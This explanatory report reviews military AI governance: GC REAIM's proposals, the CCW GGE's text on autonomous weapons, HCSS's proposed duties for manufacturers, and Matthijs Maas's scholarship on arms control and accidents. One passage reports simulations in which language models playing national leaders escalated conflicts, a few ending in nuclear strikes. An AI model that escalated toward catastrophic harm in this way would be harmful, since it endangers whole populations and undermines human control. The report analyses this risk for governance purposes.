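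The final position on nuclear weapons is narrower than the red line. The commissioners ask states to agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise nuclear use should stay under human control. AI could still analyse the radar data that a president sees before deciding, and so could mislead the president. The report warns that enemies might deceive or manipulate AI in nuclear command systems.

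The legal form is also unclear. After asking for a binding agreement, GC REAIM says states could pursue the commitment through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A government can usually withdraw a policy declaration at will. Still, this is the commission's easiest recommendation to adopt. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the commissioners are asking two of the main powers to formalise what they have already accepted.

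### Plans for lasting institutions

The commissioners want a permanent dialogue on military AI among states, armed forces, industry and civil society. It would start with a yearly REAIM meeting and could later move to an existing secretariat or into the UN. They also propose a network of experts, with a central hub, to keep trusted records, watch for new developments and advise states that lack expertise. The network would work with the UN's scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance.

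Smaller states could benefit a good deal from the network. A defence ministry with few AI specialists could use it to learn how others test a targeting aid. But neither body would have the power to inspect weapons or punish violations. The yearly schedule is also uncertain. The commission's UN paper gave September 2025 as the expected date of the third REAIM summit, but the summit took place in 2026.

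### Does "responsible AI" mean anything?

Opinio Juris criticised "responsible AI" as vague. A more serious objection is that the phrase gives governments an alternative to binding law. A state that opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons can sign a declaration on responsible use, attend the summits and tell its critics that it is taking action.

GC REAIM answers the first complaint fairly well. Its members separate legal from moral responsibility, and the duty to prevent harm from the duty to answer for it afterwards. They assign tasks to stages of a system's life, so a critic can ask a ministry whether it has trained its commanders or checked its training data. But some central terms are still vague. The commissioners follow the GGE's draft in using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment & control", which doesn't indicate how long an officer should spend on a proposed target.

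They do less to address the second worry. They insist that existing law applies in full and want states to spell out in detail which uses are unlawful, but they don't do this themselves. They quote a UN advisory body that wanted red lines against unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously, but none of their five core recommendations adopts that proposal. Only the nuclear recommendation asks for a new binding commitment.

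GC REAIM partly explains this in the UN paper by calling binding regimes "challenging for general purpose technologies". That is a fair point about AI in general, since one treaty can hardly cover both recruitment software and missiles. It is a weaker reason not to recommend a treaty on autonomous weapons, which are a much narrower category and already have their own UN talks. A voluntary framework need not compete with those talks, because armies need testing standards with or without a treaty, and a treaty would need such standards to work. The risk that the framework will displace the talks depends on whether governments treat it as preparation for law or as a substitute for it.

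### What states took from the report

The two earlier REAIM documents gained the support of 58 and 63 states. The text from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, the REAIM *Pathways to Action*, "take[s] note" of the commission's report, which in diplomatic language falls short of endorsing it. The text also invites governments and others to develop a "responsible by design" approach from planning to decommissioning.

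In places the text is more practical than the commission's core recommendations. It recommends audit trails, incident reports and a clear chain of command. An investigator looking into the bus strike would find audit trails far more useful than a statement of principles. The text also suggests that each country appoint a national contact, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Under its guidance for a targeting aid, the system should support human judgement without replacing it, and the right level of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue.

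The summit adopted the commission's phrase and many of its working methods, but left out the parts that would have constrained governments most. The *Pathways* don't mention nuclear weapons, the subject of the commission's only request for a new binding commitment. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, and states share information only where this is consistent with national security. There is no permanent institution, only a call for future hosts to build on the work.

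### The GGE's text and the duties of manufacturers

The GGE offers a more direct route to binding rules, though only for LAWS. In 2023 states asked it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and prepared successive drafts. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

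The group adopted its final text in 2026. Human Rights Watch judges in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text doesn't reflect all the progress states had made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Willemsen (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, summarises an HCSS paper, published on 9 November, on what the text means for companies that build these weapons. The paper's main finding is that the GGE places few direct obligations on manufacturers. This is partly because treaties mostly bind states, which then regulate companies. But the manufacturer often knows most about how a system behaves, and an obligation that reaches it only through each government's own laws may differ from one country to the next.

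HCSS's first proposal is continuous legal review of modified systems. This addresses a weakness that Sweijs and Romansky had identified, that an owner can change the software after an inspection. If a company updated a targeting aid to recognise new kinds of vehicle, lawyers would have to review it again because the original review didn't cover that function.

It is hard to decide which changes should require a new legal review. Sweijs has praised Ukraine for development cycles of weeks, and a full legal review of every update would make that pace impossible. A yearly review would miss most updates. A workable rule might allow minor fixes after automatic tests, but require lawyers to review the system again after any change to how it selects or engages targets. Companies would then have a reason to describe large changes as small ones, so someone outside the company would need to check.

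The second proposal, stronger technical standards, would help here. A standard could specify what a company must test and record after each kind of change. Governments could write it into purchase contracts and so bind manufacturers without waiting for a treaty.

HCSS also wants structured input from industry and independent experts when states write future rules. Diplomats need engineers to tell them whether a requirement is technically possible. But manufacturers benefit from rules that they already meet or that burden smaller competitors, so the independent experts matter as much as the companies. The proposal will work only if those experts get enough access to the technology to challenge the manufacturers' claims.

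### The decision to keep drafting

On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. States met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the GGE's text. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

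The conference didn't agree to start treaty negotiations. It told the GGE to keep drafting rules until 2028 and to recommend whether they should be legally binding, as the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The delay has one advantage for HCSS, because the text is still open and states could add a duty to review modified weapons or a formal role for outside experts. But large majorities have not been enough to start negotiations, and stricter duties on manufacturers would give reluctant governments another reason to object. Governments that want such duties sooner can put them in their own procurement contracts. The Netherlands, which led the drafting and pays for some of HCSS's research, would be an obvious place to start.

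## Matthijs Maas on arms control, accidents and global governance

After the 2017 HCSS study, Maas completed a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Copenhagen in 2021. He also worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). Much of his later work is about how states could limit a military technology that is hard to inspect and keeps changing.

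### The nuclear comparison

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), Maas draws three lessons from the history of nuclear weapons. Two are encouraging: norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised experts can get arms control started. The third is a warning about accidents.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that make the same comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy and is developed mostly by private firms. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That justifies studying nuclear history, but diplomats still need to know which lessons apply to AI.

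Maas accepts part of the criticism. Hatz cites Maas's article for the point that AI is a general-purpose technology, so competition over AI as a whole isn't an arms race, although a race in its military uses is possible.

### Norms that slow the spread of weapons

Maas's first lesson is that a norm can slow or counter proliferation once states build it into institutions. In the nuclear case, most countries gave up the option of building a bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a taboo on using nuclear weapons developed over time. In a later chapter, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) add the examples of blinding lasers, radiological weapons and the military modification of the environment. States and activists slowed or limited all of these, often more than anyone had first expected.

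This suggests that armies won't inevitably adopt AI weapons just because they are useful. It partly answers the claim that an AI arms race is already under way and countries can only join it. But Maas has also found evidence that points the other way. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, a mock interview on his blog, he says the Soviet hydrogen bomb appears to have come from independent breakthroughs, not from copying the Americans. If so, American restraint might not have stopped it.

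The comparison is weakest on inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

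Some analysts would therefore monitor chips, as inspectors monitor uranium. This could reduce the problem to a size that nuclear inspectors have handled before, according to a study that Hatz summarises. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and trained models are easy to copy. Where formal verification is impossible, Maas and others fall back on norms, openness and expert communities, though this relies heavily on norms that few inspectors could enforce.

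The politics are different too. One study in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The United States and China have no such shared view of AI. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA, reports that only 35 of the 85 states attending the 2026 REAIM summit signed its declaration, far fewer than at the two earlier summits. Neither the United States nor China signed.

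McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observes that people are turning to nuclear arms control as a model for AI after several of its treaties have collapsed. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Its record supports Maas's modest claim that norms can "counter or slow" proliferation, but doesn't show that the norms last.

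### Experts who prepare the ground

The second lesson concerns "epistemic communities", networks of people whose expertise gives them a recognised say in policy. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) uses the example of nuclear weapons. Scientists tried to bring the atom bomb under international control soon after the war, but the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed. In the 1950s and 1960s, a new group of natural and social scientists took on the narrower task of controlling systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

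A country that trusts its missile shield may be more willing to strike first, and its rival will build more missiles to get through. The scientists agreed on concrete goals, explained the ethical stakes in public and kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues. They persuaded key people in the American government, which helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Maas infers that experts could do the same for military AI before governments are ready to negotiate. Stix and Maas worry that researchers will waste this chance by quarrelling. At the time, AI policy researchers seemed split between those working on present harms and those working on future, more powerful systems. Stix and Maas recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on a practical step while disagreeing about the reasons. For example, two researchers could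 support the same ban on AI control of nuclear launches, one because current software is unreliable and the other because future software may pursue its own ends.

AI experts have a harder job than the missile scientists did. A missile shield needed large radars and launch sites, so everyone knew what a limit would cover. AI experts first have to agree on what to limit, and many of those who know the newest systems work for the companies that sell them. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, still want AI researchers to take the lead, because arms control diplomats lack the technical tools to verify an agreement.

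The nuclear case also ended badly, when President George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty after about 30 years. Later officials did not share the views that the scientists had instilled in an earlier generation.

### Accidents and meaningful human control

A "normal accident" is one that a system's structure makes unavoidable. If the parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and problems spread faster than people can respond, some failures will occur however careful everyone is. Extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity, hiding what is going on and encouraging operators to trust the machine.

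The Cold War had many close calls with nuclear weapons, even though the designers of nuclear forces had every reason to be careful. Maas infers from this that many military AI applications will stay prone to such accidents, and that assurances of "meaningful human control" are therefore "largely inadequate". Adding a human supervisor doesn't remove the conditions that produce accidents, because the supervisor depends on the same sensors as the machine, often sees only its summary and may have only seconds to decide.

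*When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, also argues that errors in nuclear command can spread undetected whether or not a person is in the loop. It proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, a method borrowed from the regulation of nuclear power stations. This limit would be more demanding than a promise of human oversight, but very hard to check, because nobody can run enough tests to measure the probability of an event that should almost never happen. Maas and colleagues say that estimates of nuclear risk are already extremely uncertain, since an all-out nuclear war has never occurred.

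The nuclear record can also support a more hopeful reading, because none of the close calls led to a nuclear war. The theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so a defence ministry can't use it to decide whether a particular system is too dangerous. It also fits some uses of AI much better than others. If a logistics program sends fuel to the wrong base, somebody has time to notice. Operators of a missile-defence system or a drone swarm have far less time, so Maas's objection to relying on a supervisor is strong in those cases.

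### Rules that outlast the technology

In a second article, *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI* (2019), Maas argues that diplomats focus too narrowly on human control over LAWS, and that new technology may bypass whatever they agree. He distinguishes two ways this can happen.

In "direct" disruption, a new capability fits none of the categories in existing law. A treaty on weapons that select and attack targets, for instance, might not cover software that ranks targets for an officer who approves each one in a few seconds. In "indirect" disruption, the new capability changes the risks or what states want. An unarmed drone that tracks submarines may break no rule on weapons but could make a nuclear power doubt that its submarines would survive a first strike.

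Maas examines three approaches to more durable rules but offers no definitive blueprint. One difficulty is that precise rules quickly become outdated. In his mock interview, he notes that the American government revised its threshold for a "supercomputer" six times, raising it from 195 million operations a second in 1991 to 85 billion by 2001.

Vague rules have the opposite problem. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, gives the example of a 1984 American computer-crime law that, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with their spouse.

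One option is to keep the duty general and update the tests used to apply it. Article 36 legal reviews of new weapons already work this way, since the duty to carry them out applies whatever the weapon is. HCSS's proposal to repeat reviews when systems are modified would extend this approach to software. The main weakness is that each state reviews its own weapons.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command compared

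Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke ask in their 2023 chapter whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe. They set the threshold at one million deaths, over a period of minutes to several years and across several regions. They admit that any threshold is contestable, but it lets them compare weapons by scale, whereas the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems has mostly been about law and human dignity.

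They conclude that LAWS are unlikely to reach the threshold in the near future. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had estimated that small killer drones might cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the price, an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, somewhat less than one American Minuteman III missile with its three warheads. At the same failure rate, an attack with a million casualties would take two million drones.

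Maas and his co-authors doubted that anyone could obtain so many armed drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use up small attack drones far faster than that. The authors accepted, however, that catastrophic attacks could become possible if the factories making consumer drones switched to weapons. About five million consumer drones were sold in 2020.

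Their other reasons are more convincing today. A terrorist group would struggle to prepare an attack on that scale undetected, and a state that wants to kill a million people has other weapons for it. The authors do not rule out some worse cases, such as drones that carry biological agents or a government that uses autonomous weapons for genocide at home.

Nuclear weapons pass the threshold easily. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. AI therefore doesn't need to kill anyone directly to be part of a catastrophe; it only has to make nuclear war more likely. The chapter describes six routes:

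| Where AI comes in | How it could lead to nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Launch decisions | A system with authority to launch acts on a false alarm |
| Time pressure | Faster fighting, or fear of the rival's AI, pushes leaders into a mistake |
| Supporting systems | A fault in a power grid or an intelligence network spreads to nuclear forces |
| Information | Disinformation confuses leaders, or a third party uses it to provoke a war between two others |
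| Cyberattack | Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command, or an attack on ordinary forces looks like an attempt to do so |
| Tracking of nuclear forces | Drones that find submarines make a first strike more tempting, or make the other side fear one |

The first route gets the most public attention, although few governments seem to want it. The Soviet Union did build Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could launch its missiles if sensors detected an attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost. Perimeter still had a few human operators.

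Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models played national leaders. All five models in one test escalated, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A later test on 12 models found that better reasoning didn't solve the problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies that such experiments assume AI would make a decision that no government is likely to hand over. It argues that the danger lies in arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed, a view close to the chapter's.

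In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) calls AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk. Garcia was one of the GC REAIM commissioners, and their proposal to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands directly addresses the first route but does little about the other five, in which a person still gives the order.

Some of those routes call for agreements between rivals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests modelling an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the Americans and Soviets signed during the Cold War. The proposed agreement, which GC REAIM's members also discussed, would give governments a forum for sharing information about deployed systems.

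The chapter's list also barely covers AI-run cyberattacks that could be catastrophic without involving nuclear weapons. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have underestimated this danger.

### The 2025 book

Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) grew out of his thesis and runs to more than 600 pages. It examines civilian, military and highly advanced AI through three "lenses".

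The first lens, sociotechnical change, focuses on how a technology changes society rather than on the technology itself. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, explains that Maas separates four levels: techniques, capabilities, applications and impacts. For example, a neural network (technique) might tell a tank from a tractor (capability), which lets a drone attack tanks (application), so that tanks can no longer cross open ground in war (impact).

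Maas doubts that states should ban AI techniques. According to Chesterman, this is because techniques have both civilian and military uses, or don't correspond to a clear harm. A ban on neural networks would restrict hospital scanners but not a drone that recognises tanks by some other method. Maas prefers to focus on capabilities. He finds that bans and red lines have worked better in the past, but they require negotiators to specify the harm they want to prevent. He sees growing support for a red line against AI in nuclear command and control.

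He also asks how far different military uses of AI are "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant". Nuclear launch looks fairly tolerant, because few governments want to automate it and all of them would suffer from a mistake. Target recognition on cheap drones looks resistant, because it gives an army an immediate advantage and uses civilian parts. A negotiator who starts with the tolerant uses will get agreements sooner, but those agreements may only prohibit things nobody was planning to do.

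The second lens, governance disruption, extends the 2019 article. AI can open gaps that lawmakers have to fill, take over work that lawyers and officials now do, or weaken a body of law until states stop following it. It could also help to enforce law, and the book surveys its use in monitoring arms control. But Maas says in his mock interview that states should automate only the uncontested parts of international law, and he warns that false data can make such systems produce wrong results. Both problems arise in arms control, where a state that hides missiles has a reason to feed the monitoring system false data.

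The third lens is regime complexity. A regime complex is a set of overlapping agreements and institutions with no single authority over them. Military AI already has one, made up of the GGE, the REAIM summits, NATO's principles and UN resolutions. Maas thinks this variety has advantages, because several institutions can try different solutions and no one can capture them all. His critics answer that powerful states will pick whichever forum suits them. The split between the GGE's treaty talks and the voluntary REAIM declarations gives the critics some support.

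A related worry is that new norms would dilute existing law. Sweijs and Romansky cite a 2023 review by Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for this view. The citation does not show that Maas opposes new norms, because Hatz describes the work as a literature review of proposals for new international AI institutions, and such a review can include objections its writers do not share. The argument in Maas's 2019 article depends on norms taking hold, and in his book he is open to small groups of like-minded states settling them first, even if that fragments the system further.

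### Company power and the word "we"

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, praises the book for connecting debates that are usually held separately. His main complaint is that Maas writes about what "we" should do about AI, a word Chesterman counts more than 400 times. States, international bodies and companies have different powers and want different things, so showing why the world needs rules doesn't explain why anyone with power would make them.

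Chesterman thinks companies are the book's biggest omission. A few firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Maas acknowledges a "strong private sector dynamic" but, in Chesterman's view, treats companies mainly as participants in institutions that states run. Rayón-Viña similarly argues that Maas says too little about who gains and loses from each reform, or why those who profit from secrecy and speed would accept limits.

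The point applies especially to military AI, because an army that rents a general-purpose model depends on its maker for updates. Shortly after the book appeared, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fell out publicly after Anthropic asked that its model Claude not be used for lethal decisions or domestic mass surveillance. The company was trying to set limits that no treaty contained. But the dispute suggests that the firms Chesterman describes aren't sovereign, because a government customer can refuse their terms.

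Maas has not published a reply to Chesterman. His mock interview, which came out before the review, does address a related doubt about whether international governance is realistic at all. Maas answers that a regime can be effective without being a single worldwide treaty, that political conditions for controlling technology have changed suddenly before, and that much of the book also applies to national law.

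The last of these answers is the most useful against Chesterman, because companies have to obey national law. Chesterman himself cites American controls on advanced chips as proof that states still have power over companies. He also notes that this power can easily lapse, as when the Trump administration declined to enforce the controls on the weights of some advanced models that the Biden administration had adopted in January 2025.
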